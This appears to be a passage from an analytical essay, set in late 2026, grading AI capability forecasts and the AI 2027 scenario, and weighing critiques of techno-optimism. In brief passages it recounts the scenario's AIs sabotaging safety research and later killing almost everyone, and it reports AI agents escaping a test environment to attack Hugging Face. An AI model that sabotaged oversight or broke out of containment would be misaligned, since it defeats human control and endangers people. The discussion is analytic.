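| LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above the panel's average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate | Most of the panel: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
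| SWE-bench Verified | A separate 2025 survey: 88% by the end of 2025 | 81% |
| Solving an open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium problem | AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most of the panel: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

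Progress was faster than every forecast except the one for SWE-bench, and the largest errors were in mathematics. On Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had given only a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem of Millennium difficulty by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who foresaw the progress in mathematics, in a July 2025 forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

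Todd gives two reasons for his errors, and both probably apply to other forecasters. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. When a model's score rises from 2% to 4%, it has doubled, and an equal step from 10% would take it to 20%. A forecaster who adds two percentage points each time would predict 12%, and will be far too low within a few steps.

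Longer-range models had the same kind of error. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train something like a human brain, and from that forecast a median date of 2050 for human-level AI. Tom Davidson's later model gave 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, computing power and algorithms have improved faster than Davidson assumed, and with updated figures his model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

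Todd found that the leaders of AI companies were the only large group that was too optimistic, and he thinks they were only slightly so. He suggests that whatever they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months. But 18 months is three times the forecast, which is a large error for anyone who has to plan around it.

Most of the tests in the table have answers that a computer can check, and AI companies train heavily on such problems. METR found much weaker results on open-ended work, such as designing useful new evaluations, and few people have made forecasts about such work. The table is therefore much stronger evidence that forecasters underestimated AI in mathematics and programming than that they underestimated it in general.

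Forecasts about the wider economy were more accurate. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd says there hasn't been one. So the people who were most wrong about mathematics were about right on jobs, and a forecaster who knew every score in the table in advance might well have predicted too much economic change.

### What *AI 2027* predicted

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from the middle of 2025. Its unreliable AI agents gradually become good programmers, and by early 2026 they speed up the company's algorithmic progress by 50%. China is behind and steals OpenBrain's best model in February 2027. In March, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a superhuman programmer, which together match 50,000 of the best human programmers, each working at 30 times human speed. Algorithms then improve four times as fast as they would without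 AI, but overall progress is only about twice as fast, because half of it comes from additional computing power. AI improves itself to superintelligence within about a year of automating coding.

The story splits into two endings after staff find signs that the AIs are sabotaging safety research. In the ending that the authors considered more likely, OpenBrain keeps racing, and in 2030 AIs with goals of their own use a biological weapon to kill almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and keeps its AI under control. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said the authors had tried to write a happy ending that depended less on luck but could not make one realistic.

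The interview also explains the date. Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024, when Kokotajlo's median was 2027. The median had moved later by the time they published, but moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting. They knew many of the details were improbable, and Lifland recalled giving the AIs' specific goals a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

### How *AI 2027* has done so far

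*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), published in February, checked the first part of the scenario. It estimated how fast each measure had moved relative to the scenario, where 1 means as fast as predicted and 0.5 means half as fast. The scenario had the top score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best real model reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue, at about $20 billion, slightly beat the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted.

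Overall, they concluded that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the year of runaway progress that the scenario places in 2027 would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July, newer data had raised the estimate to about 75%, which would move that period to between roughly August 2027 and late 2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%.

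The authors graded their own predictions, though they published every judgement in a spreadsheet. The 65% is an average over categories of prediction; the individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The time horizon is the hardest to grade. It grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of their April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the graph they published, which contained an error. The 0.66 is the fairer grade because readers in 2025 saw the graph.

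Most of the descriptive predictions for 2025 also held up. For example, in the scenario, early personal-assistant agents struggle to attract many users, while more specialised coding agents start to change programmers' work. That is close to what happened, and predicting it required judging how widely agents would be used as well as what they could do.

### Revisions in both directions

The authors have since changed their forecasts several times. The table shows their median dates for full coding automation, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

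| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | A new model with smaller research speed-ups before full coding automation |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in METR's time horizons |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods based on programmers' productivity and company revenue |

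The change in December 2025 came mostly from better modelling and less from new evidence. The old model had put superhuman coding in 2027 or 2028, and the new one put it in 2032. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened the estimated doubling time of the time horizon from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought full coding automation would need from three years to one. This second change was a judgement about what the milestone requires, and it could easily reverse.

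METR's assessment of Anthropic then led to the November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given only a 50% chance of one before 2029. The surprise came from how much AI helps research before coding is fully automated, which the December model had revised downwards. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model had put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November below 4%.

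After a surprise this large, it is reasonable to doubt the measurement as well as the model. Suppose METR's methods would produce such a high estimate 80% of the time if the speed-up were really that large and 20% of the time if it were smaller. The estimate would then raise the probability of a speed-up that large from 4% to only about 14%. Lifland and colleagues mostly blamed the model. That is defensible because they had never fully trusted it, but only if they had distrusted it a great deal.

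They also tried several simpler methods. Extending the recent trend in a straight line put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in the second half of 2027, and extending employees' reports of their own productivity put it in mid-2028. Most of these methods rely on data from one company, Anthropic, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

### Jobs, markets and protest

*AI 2027* makes fairly modest social predictions for 2026. By late that year, AI has taken some jobs and created others. The market for junior software engineers is "in turmoil", but people who can manage teams of AIs earn a great deal. The stock market has risen 30% over the year, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington.

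The absence of a large effect on employment fits the prediction about jobs, which mentions only "some". "Turmoil" is too vague to score. The predictions about shares and the protest include numbers, and the deadline for both is the end of December. A 30% rise in shares would only weakly support the story, since share prices move for many reasons.

The scenario gives the largest AI company annual revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic's at about $65 billion. Customers were therefore paying far more for AI than this unusually aggressive scenario had assumed, but total employment had still not changed much.

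A rival scenario shows that a forecast of AI's capabilities is little help in predicting what happens to the economy. In February 2026 the financial newsletter Citrini Research published a story in which AI agents rapidly replace software engineers, financial advisers and middle managers. Fortune (2026) reported that unemployment in the story rises above 10%, well-paid borrowers default on their mortgages, and the stock market falls 38%. The story is set in 2028, so events have not proved it wrong. The earlier scenario also starts from AI agents that can do a lot of office work, but in that one shares rise by almost a third. The outcomes differ mostly because of whether the income from AI reaches people who spend it.

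Kokotajlo's August 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, is further evidence that the social part is harder to predict. It correctly predicted AI that reasons step by step, training runs costing $100 million and American restrictions on chip exports. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists the scenario's main errors. AI beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2022, not in 2025 as predicted, and the chip restrictions also came in 2022, about two years sooner than predicted. The predicted rise in AI-generated propaganda did not happen. Scott Alexander, who runs Astral Codex Ten, also helped write *AI 2027*, so his praise for Kokotajlo's earlier scenario is not independent.

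### Believers and sceptics in November 2026

METR's report changed many people's minds. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, published on the military news site Defense One, Croxton (2026) wrote that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as next year. Mowshowitz reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher once known for arguing that AI would take off slowly, thinks AIs could take over within six to 12 months and has called for a pause.

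Two days after METR's report appeared, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. Researchers' concern was not only a reaction to METR's report.

Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks some people are overreacting, and that many should have changed their minds months earlier, because AI companies had been describing the same acceleration all along.

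Karthik Tadepalli goes further in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), having largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier article but since become less comfortable with them. One objection is that the report covers AI's ability to speed up AI research, but an AI that beats top experts at everything may also need data from other fields, which could take much longer to collect. Someone who already expected progress to stall at that stage would find no reason in METR's report to change their mind. This objection is right, and it weakens the forecast of top-expert AI before 2028 much more than the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher.

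Tadepalli also suspects that computing power for experiments explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in the amount used for experiments. If the amount used for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be about 1.24 times as fast even without extra help from AI. This is plausible, because a company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power. In that case AI would still be an indirect cause, but the company would have to keep buying or diverting chips to sustain the gain.

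The staff estimates of productivity also look too high. Tadepalli calculates that if AI made researchers seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, which implies that AI makes them only about 1.3 times as fast. But OpenAI asked how much the newest AI was worth compared with GPT-5.2, an earlier but already useful model, rather than with no AI. The true figure is therefore probably well above 1.3, though 12 is still hard to believe.

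Tadepalli adds that Google DeepMind caught up with its rivals in 2026, although most people thought its internal models were weaker. Catching up should have been very difficult if better internal models were now the main source of progress.

### Testing forecasts that keep changing

Critics of the AI Futures Project often object that nobody can test a date that changes every quarter. If 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher, the group will presumably have already moved to a later date. Tadepalli similarly complains that people's updates are "suspiciously asymmetric".

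The group replies that it publishes concrete predictions so that others can "evaluate years later who was right". It also says that it moves its dates both earlier and later, and it moved them later in December 2025. This is a good answer to the general objection, because forecasters who never changed their minds would be ignoring evidence, and a new forecast doesn't erase the old one. A standard way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The group's probabilities for top-expert AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. If it arrives in time, the member who said 65% scores 0.12 and the one who said 35% scores 0.42, where lower is better. If it doesn't, the scores are reversed.

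The reply works less well for the group as a whole, because a range centred on 50% cannot turn out badly wrong. The forecasts' conditions are a bigger problem. The August forecasts assume that AI development goes "as fast as is technically feasible", and the November one assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Companies and governments will probably slow AI down at least a little, as the forecasters are urging them to do. If the predicted event then hasn't happened by the forecast date, people will argue about whether the slowdown was large enough to explain the miss. The forecasters could prevent much of that argument by stating now how long a pause would have to be to break the conditions.

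The tails of the forecasts are easier to test. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that full coding automation would come after April 2030, while Lifland's equivalent date was October 2070. If AI companies still need human programmers in the summer of 2030, and nobody has deliberately held the technology back, that will count strongly against Kokotajlo's forecast but not Lifland's.

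## The claim that optimism about AI's social effects outruns the evidence

People who agree on when superhuman AI will arrive can disagree about whether it will make life better. Kokotajlo expects it soon and thinks it could kill almost everyone. Some of the best-known people in American technology also expect it soon, but they promise longer lives, cures for most diseases and enormous wealth. Critics object that evidence about what AI can do, even when it is good, does little to support such promises.

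### What the optimists promise

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil expects medicine to improve as fast as computing, so that from around 2030 the most careful people gain at least a year of life expectancy for every year they live. He relies on his law of accelerating returns and on many charts showing progress on literacy, poverty, violence and other measures. The charts are good evidence that life has improved, but social progress can't keep doubling as computing power does. Literacy, for example, can't double once most people can read.

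In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) claims that more technology can solve any material problem. He wants AI and cheap energy to push as many prices as possible to nearly zero, and thinks the human population could easily reach 50 billion. He argues mostly from history, saying that inventions dealt with hunger, darkness and cold, and that the past 300 years prove technology raises wages. His main conditions are free markets and no slowdown in AI.

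In June 2025, Altman predicted in *The Gentle Singularity* that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He expected whole classes of jobs to disappear, but he also expected the world to get rich so quickly that it could consider policies it could never afford before. He cited scientists who said AI had made them two or three times as productive, AI's growing role in AI research, and how well people had adapted to new jobs after the Industrial Revolution. His forecast depended on good governance, AI that reliably does what people want, and cheap access for everyone.

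Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes the most careful case. In 2024 Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, imagined millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and asked what would happen over the next five to ten years "if everything goes right". His answer was 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine. That would include preventing or treating nearly all infectious disease, eliminating most cancer, curing most mental illness and doubling the human lifespan to 150. Amodei also thought AI could speed up growth in poor countries and reduce global inequality, though only if people made a deliberate effort to share the benefits. He rejected the idea that superhuman AI would transform the world within days, because he thought five things would limit it:

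- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists already have plenty of theories, but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead, however intelligent they are.
- **People.** Laws, habits and fears have held back nuclear power and supersonic flight.
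- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Both chief executives have since written more about what could go wrong. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei warned of mass unemployment, extreme concentration of wealth and other dangers, though he still thought the odds were good if people acted carefully. In March, Fortune (2026) reported Altman's prediction that GDP might plummet in a "forever deflationary world". In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote that a good future "will not happen automatically" and that automating everything would be dangerous. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. But in July Altman said superintelligence would be "hugely positive, awesome for the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks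 the singularity is already here*), so he has not become steadily more cautious.

### The critics' claim, premise by premise

The environmental website Resilience makes the charge bluntly. Resilience's *Altman to humanity* (2026) accuses the AI industry of relying on what AI will supposedly do instead of what it can do now. A more careful version goes like this:

1. Optimists argue mostly from what AI can do, or will soon be able to do, to large benefits for society.
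2. Evidence that AI is capable is not evidence that people will use it widely.
3. Evidence of wide use is not evidence that people will share the gains.
4. Neither is evidence that governments, schools and other institutions will adapt.
5. So optimists need separate evidence for use, sharing and adaptation.
6. They have little of it.
7. So their optimism outruns the evidence.

The optimists could still be right even if the argument succeeds. Premises 2 to 4 are a little too strong, because capability is some evidence of use. A drug that works, for example, is more likely to reach patients than one that doesn't. The critics only need the weaker claim that capability is not nearly enough evidence.

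The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend the second premise in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate the stages of inventing AI methods, building products, adopting the products and reorganising work around them, and argue that the pace of the later stages depends on how fast people and organisations can change. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades too. Adoption has been somewhat faster than forecasters expected, but AI was doing only about 6% of work tasks at the end of 2025.

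The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson provide the most support for the third premise. In *Power and Progress* (2023), they argue that wages don't automatically follow productivity. Suppose ten workers make 100 chairs a day, and then a machine lets one worker make all 100. Output per worker rises from 10 to 100, but if the firm can sell only 100 chairs, a second worker adds nothing, so the employer has no reason to hire one or to pay more. Technology can therefore reduce what an extra worker adds even while it raises average output per worker. This is a problem for Andreessen's argument that technology must raise wages because employers pay for what an extra worker adds. Acemoglu and Johnson think workers gain when technology creates new tasks for them and they have enough power to claim a share.

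The philosopher John Danaher's article *Techno-Optimism* (2022) discusses a problem that supports the fourth premise. Technology can do harm as well as good, so a society needs a way to choose the good uses. Markets select for profit, democracies for popularity, scientific institutions for replicability, and regulators for compliance. None of them selects directly for what makes life better, although the results often overlap with it. OpenAI evidently doesn't regard the problem as solved. In August 2026, Ball's *Introducing Intelligence Age* announced a team at the company whose main question is how to restructure free society for advanced AI.

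Premise 1 is the least fair of the seven. It describes much of Altman's essay well, but Andreessen argues mainly from economic history, and Amodei discusses obstacles outside AI at length.

Whatley and Agar (2025) offer a psychological explanation called horizon bias, the tendency to expect technological breakthroughs too soon, especially after someone has laid out clear steps towards them. Politicians and scientists, for example, have been promising a cure for cancer since Richard Nixon was president. The bias isn't universal, since most forecasters over the past two years have expected AI's abilities to improve more slowly than they did. It fits Kurzweil's predictions about schools, roads and lifespans much better. Whatley and Agar also point out that companies profit from such promises. Even *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, published in a newsletter that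 favours faster growth, called Altman "hardly a disinterested observer". His interest is a reason to check his claims, but it doesn't make them false.

### Decades of medical progress in a few years

Amodei's promise about medicine is the best test of the critics' claim, because he gives numbers and explains his reasoning. It depends on at least six links, each with different evidence:

| Link | Evidence so far |
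|---|---|
| AI can do the work of excellent biologists | Some: AlphaFold and AI's proofs in mathematics, but weak results on open-ended research tasks |
| Major discoveries come ten times as often | Past examples and Amodei's judgement |
| Trials confirm the cures quickly | Plenty of data on earlier drugs, which are mostly slow; little on ageing |
| Doctors and patients use the cures | Plenty of data on earlier medicine, mostly encouraging in rich countries |
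| Poorer people get them too | Historical data only, with long delays |
| Pensions, insurers and regulators adapt | Almost none |

Amodei estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and that these discoveries account for more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks AI could make them at least ten times as frequent. A few scientists make many of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could have come much earlier. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a general tool. This is reasonable evidence that cleverer researchers would help, but the examples are all successes, so they don't show how many equally clever ideas failed.

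A tenfold speed-up in the major discoveries also isn't enough by itself to reach Amodei's figure. If those discoveries account for half of progress and the other half continues at its old pace, biology moves 5.5 times as fast and makes 55 years of progress in ten. If the other half is slow follow-up work that every discovery needs, the whole process goes only 1.8 times as fast and makes 18 years of progress in ten. Nearly everything else would have to speed up as well, which Amodei expects because he thinks the rest of biology and medicine mostly follows from the major discoveries.

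His claim about cancer goes further than his own figures support. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, and suggests that AI could cut both deaths and new cases by 95% or more. At that rate, 50 to 100 years of progress would reduce the death rate by 64% to 87%, and a 95% reduction would take about 148 years. AI might lead to much larger reductions than the past trend implies, but the trend isn't evidence that it will.

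Amodei is more convincing about clinical trials. He argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and the statistics support him. By a standard formula, a trial needs about 2,800 cases of a disease to reliably detect that a drug cuts the risk by 10%, but only about 65 if the drug halves it. He cites the COVID vaccines, which regulators approved in nine months, and thinks that about a year per drug is possible.

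However, those vaccines were an unusually easy case. Infections were so common that the trials quickly collected enough cases, and governments paid for factories in advance. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. Enrolling more patients helps a trial detect a weak effect, but it doesn't make a delayed effect appear sooner, so a drug that prevents dementia 20 years later could need a 20-year trial. Amodei sees this problem with ageing and hopes researchers will find early biological signs that reliably predict lifespan. Until they do, no one could confirm within ten years that the human lifespan had doubled.

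Amodei says people generally use a drug once it exists, which he considers unusual among technologies. That is mostly true in rich countries. But he also mentions smallpox, which wasn't eradicated until about 1980, although Edward Jenner tested his vaccine in 1796. In the years between, the main obstacles were making the vaccine, transporting it and reaching people.

The last step in the argument, from longer lives to sounder public finances, gets the least attention. Amodei suggests that if people live much longer and healthier lives, Social Security and Medicare, the American pension and health programmes for older people, will be in a far better position. Less disease would reduce medical costs, but a person who works from 22 to 67 and lives to 150 would pay in for 45 years and draw a pension for 83. Social Security's finances would improve only if people retired decades later, and governments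 have found it hard to raise the retirement age by even two years.

The critics are therefore right about this promise, though there is some evidence beyond the first link. The best data, on trials and the use of drugs, come from medicine before AI. Evidence is thinnest on whether AI can speed up discovery tenfold and on whether institutions would cope.

### Conditional promises and the historical record

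If accused of certainty, Amodei and Altman could fairly reply that they never promised a good outcome, only described one that would follow under certain conditions. But it is hard to dispute that life will be much better if everything goes right, and the important question is how likely that is. Altman's conditions include good governance and wide access, which critics doubt will happen, and much of the missing evidence concerns whether they will.

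Amodei's condition also makes his promise hard to test. His five to ten years begin when powerful AI arrives, and there is no agreed way to recognise it. In 2024 he thought it could come as early as 2026, and early in 2026 he thought it could be one or two years away. AI can now prove famous unsolved theorems, which was one of his criteria, but it still does badly at some open-ended research. If the cures are late, he can say that the five to ten years began later. He could prevent this by announcing when he thinks powerful AI has arrived.

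History gives the optimists better support. Altman and Pachocki compare AI with electricity, and write that by the end of the twentieth century American lives were about 23 years longer and incomes about 50% higher. They understate their case, since US output per person rose roughly fivefold between 1920 and 2000. Two centuries of data clearly show that technology helped make ordinary people much richer and healthier.

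Acemoglu and Johnson emphasise that many British workers saw little or no rise in real wages during the first decades of industrialisation, while their hours grew longer and cities became less healthy. Wages rose strongly later, after new industries needed more workers, and unions and the vote gave those workers more power. Altman calls job change after the Industrial Revolution a good example of how quickly people adapt, but critics can use the same period as their best evidence that gains can take a long time to spread. The record supports optimism about people's grandchildren much more than about workers who lose their jobs in the next ten years.

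Andreessen also cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create, and concludes that innovation is philanthropic by a ratio of 50 to 1. But the 2% figure doesn't show how other people divide the remaining 98%. If a machine saves businesses $100 million and its inventor keeps $2 million, the other $98 million could go to customers as lower prices, to workers as higher pay or to the businesses' owners as profit.

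Even widely shared gains might not make people much happier. Danaher calls this the treadmill critique and cites Nicholas Agar's argument that people get used to improvements and then want more. Altman almost concedes the point when he writes that expectations will rise as quickly as capabilities. Danaher replies that the critique applies mainly to feelings of satisfaction. A child who survives an infection is better off whether or not her parents take her survival for granted. Amodei's promises about disease are therefore less vulnerable to this objection than Altman's promise that "we'll all get better stuff".

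### Acting before the evidence arrives

Governments that wait for evidence of AI's social effects might have no time left to act if change comes quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years and force people to make several decisions that are hard to reverse, for example about new weapons or the rights of digital minds. That possibility is a good reason to prepare, but not to be optimistic. Governments can prepare for rapid change without believing it is likely, and MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend preparing for dangers as well as benefits.

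Andreessen claims that any slowdown in AI will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and that such deaths are "a form of murder". About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay would result in six million more deaths. But if the same delay reduced the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save about eight million lives on average, counting only people alive today. Both assumptions are invented, and a small change in either could reverse the result. Andreessen would need to estimate both effects to justify calling delay murder.

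Danaher agrees with the critics that strong optimism about future technology is indefensible, because nobody can predict technology more than a few years ahead with any confidence. He defends the more modest view that a good future is possible, that it depends partly on what people do together, and that believing they can bring it about makes them more likely to try. On this view, optimism is partly a commitment to build the necessary institutions, so just waiting for technology to help doesn't count as optimism.

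Optimism about our ability to influence events is a sensible attitude, but the evidence that it helps is weak. Danaher cites studies in which people with HIV or breast cancer who believed they could influence events tended to do better, but healthier patients may have had more reason to be hopeful. Acting on optimism is also harder for a society than for a patient, because people in a society want different things and can block one another.

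A commitment also needs someone to carry it out. In April, Fortune (2026) reported on an OpenAI policy paper that suggested public wealth funds and shorter working weeks to spread the gains from superintelligence. Critics called the paper a cover for "regulatory nihilism". OpenAI described the ideas as a starting point for discussion, so they don't yet commit the company to anything. Danaher's defence would apply much better to a company that said how much it would pay into such a fund and when.

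### The same charge against forecasts of catastrophe

Danaher points out that if nobody can predict the effects of future technology, pessimists are in the same position as optimists. Amodei similarly criticizes people who think AI will inevitably seek power and destroy humanity. He says they mistake "a vague conceptual argument" for proof, and that people who don't work with AI every day underestimate how often neat stories turn out wrong. He is right, and the warning applies equally to neat stories about cures. Mowshowitz, replying to Altman in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, says it is very clear that things will not be fine by default, but that confidence also needs evidence.

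West Coast Stat Views' *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* (2026) treats AI optimists and doomsters as rival sects that share a faith in enormous and imminent change. The blog post is mostly mockery, but it is right that the two views are connected, because someone who doubts that AI will become far more capable than people has a reason to reject predictions of both a golden age and an AI takeover.

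Slow diffusion and unequal sharing are strong objections to promises of abundance but weak ones to forecasts of an AI-assisted biological attack. A cure has to pass trials, and then somebody has to manufacture it, pay for it and deliver it to millions of people. A small group that used AI to make and release a dangerous virus could skip all of that. The objections do apply to forecasts of mass unemployment, such as Citrini's story, because AI can't replace most office workers until most offices use it.

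Forecasts of an AI takeover also need evidence for other claims, including that an AI would try to take control and that people would fail to stop it. In July, AI agents running on OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the models were still pursuing a task people had given them, and that OpenAI could shut them down. The incident is good evidence that AI systems can break out of their limits in harmful ways, but much weaker evidence that people will permanently lose control.

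Pessimists can also justify acting on a lower probability than optimists can. In *What is Techno-Optimism?*, Königs (2022) imagines a technology with an 80% chance of improving life and a 20% chance of wiping out humanity. He thinks someone who accepts these odds is a pessimist, even though she believes the technology will probably help, because she should prefer to do without it. Danaher defines an optimist as someone who thinks technology will help the good prevail over the bad, while Königs asks whether the possible results, weighted by their probabilities, are better than the status quo.

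Surveys can make AI researchers look more optimistic than they are by Königs's definition. Many respondents to the 2023 survey who expected mostly good outcomes also saw a real chance of extremely bad ones. Whether they count as optimists depends on how small a risk of extinction is acceptable, which Königs leaves open. Still, a pessimist can't justify every precaution by assigning a small probability to a terrible outcome without supporting that estimate.

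### Unpredictable but good

Some optimists think that nobody can foresee what will happen after the singularity but also that it will be wonderful, and these beliefs seem to conflict. Altman wrote in 2025 that it was hard to imagine what people would have discovered by 2035, but he expected living through the changes to feel "impressive but manageable". He added that, "if history is any guide", people would find new things to do and want.

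Altman now seems to trust history less. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he said on a podcast in December that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", five months after saying that the singularity was already under way. He found it hard to judge what models much smarter than people would be able to do, or how quickly. 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026), a Chinese report with an edited transcript, summarises him as saying that history is no longer a reliable guide. If that is his view, he can't keep using the Industrial Revolution as evidence that people will adapt.

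An optimist can believe without contradiction that superintelligence will be good for people and that its actions can't be predicted, just as people could predict that Deep Blue would win without predicting its moves. But those people knew that its engineers had built it to win a game with a clear winner. To predict that superintelligence will be good for people, an optimist needs to know what it will try to do, who will control it and what counts as a good result. None of this can be learned from trends in computing power. Altman himself listed making AI do what people want as an unsolved problem.

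If nobody could predict anything about life beyond Vinge's horizon, there would be no grounds for expecting either paradise or extinction. Amodei avoids this problem by rejecting the horizon. He thinks experiments, laws and human habits will slow change enough for people to make educated guesses about the following decade. His view is consistent, and it lets him make predictions about particular diseases, which could prove wrong.

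Altman told the podcast that governments would need to stop AI from becoming too much more intelligent than people, so that people could still "make good predictions about the future". Such limits would make an optimistic forecast easier to support. But much of the optimism in his 2025 essay had rested on AI doing a decade's research in a year or even a month, and limits strict enough to keep the future predictable would probably rule out that pace.

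## Why the social consequences of technology have been hard to predict

Forecasts about the social effects of new machines, made long before AI existed, give some support to critics of AI optimism. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, and experts did little better than non-experts.

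Forecasts of the technology itself can be quite good. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Albright (2002) found in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* that fewer than half had arrived by then, but about 80% of those in computing and communications had.

### Why effects are harder to foresee than machines

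The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can scientifically predict the long-run course of history, because it depends strongly on what people know, and nobody can know today what people will first discover tomorrow. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, he thought eclipse predictions had given people false hope of predicting history. Astronomers can say outright that an eclipse will happen because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, unlike societies. Most scientific predictions are conditional, such as "if X happens, Y will follow". Popper also distinguished laws from trends, which can stop when the conditions behind them change.

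Perone, in *The same old historicism, now on AI*, accuses Kurzweil and other futurists of treating exponential trends as laws of history, which is a fair criticism of the law of accelerating returns. But Popper's argument against historicism proves less than he thought. Even if we can't describe a discovery in advance, we may still be able to predict that someone will make it. Nobody in 1975 could have designed the chips of 2015, yet people who extended Moore's law got the number of transistors roughly right. Popper's argument is stronger against forecasts of social effects, which often depend on exactly what people invent and what else they invent at the same time.

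In a 1936 article, the sociologist Robert Merton asked why deliberate actions so often have results that nobody intended. Some of his answers were that people know too little, assume that what worked before will work again, and want the immediate result so much that they ignore other effects. He also noticed that a public prediction can change the outcome. Marx expected workers to get poorer as wealth became more concentrated. Merton thought socialist campaigning had helped workers organise, which slowed or prevented what Marx had predicted.

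People act on forecasts, which probably makes forecasts of technical progress more accurate and forecasts of social harm less accurate. Chip companies used Moore's law as a schedule, which helped it come true, while a forecast of mass unemployment gives governments and unions a reason to prevent those job losses.

David Collingridge, who studied the control of technology, described a related problem in 1980. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes his summary, which begins "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the harm is obvious, businesses and households depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

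In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson thinks the dilemma is real but less severe than its starkest versions suggest. Even when a new factory uses a novel process, its smoke contains chemicals that scientists understand, so regulators already have some relevant knowledge. Nuclear power has done far less damage than many people in the 1970s expected, partly because engineers could build several layers of safety into a small number of plants. Parson finds risks harder to manage when they depend on how people respond to a technology, or when the technology is a broad and loosely defined capability, and both conditions apply to AI.

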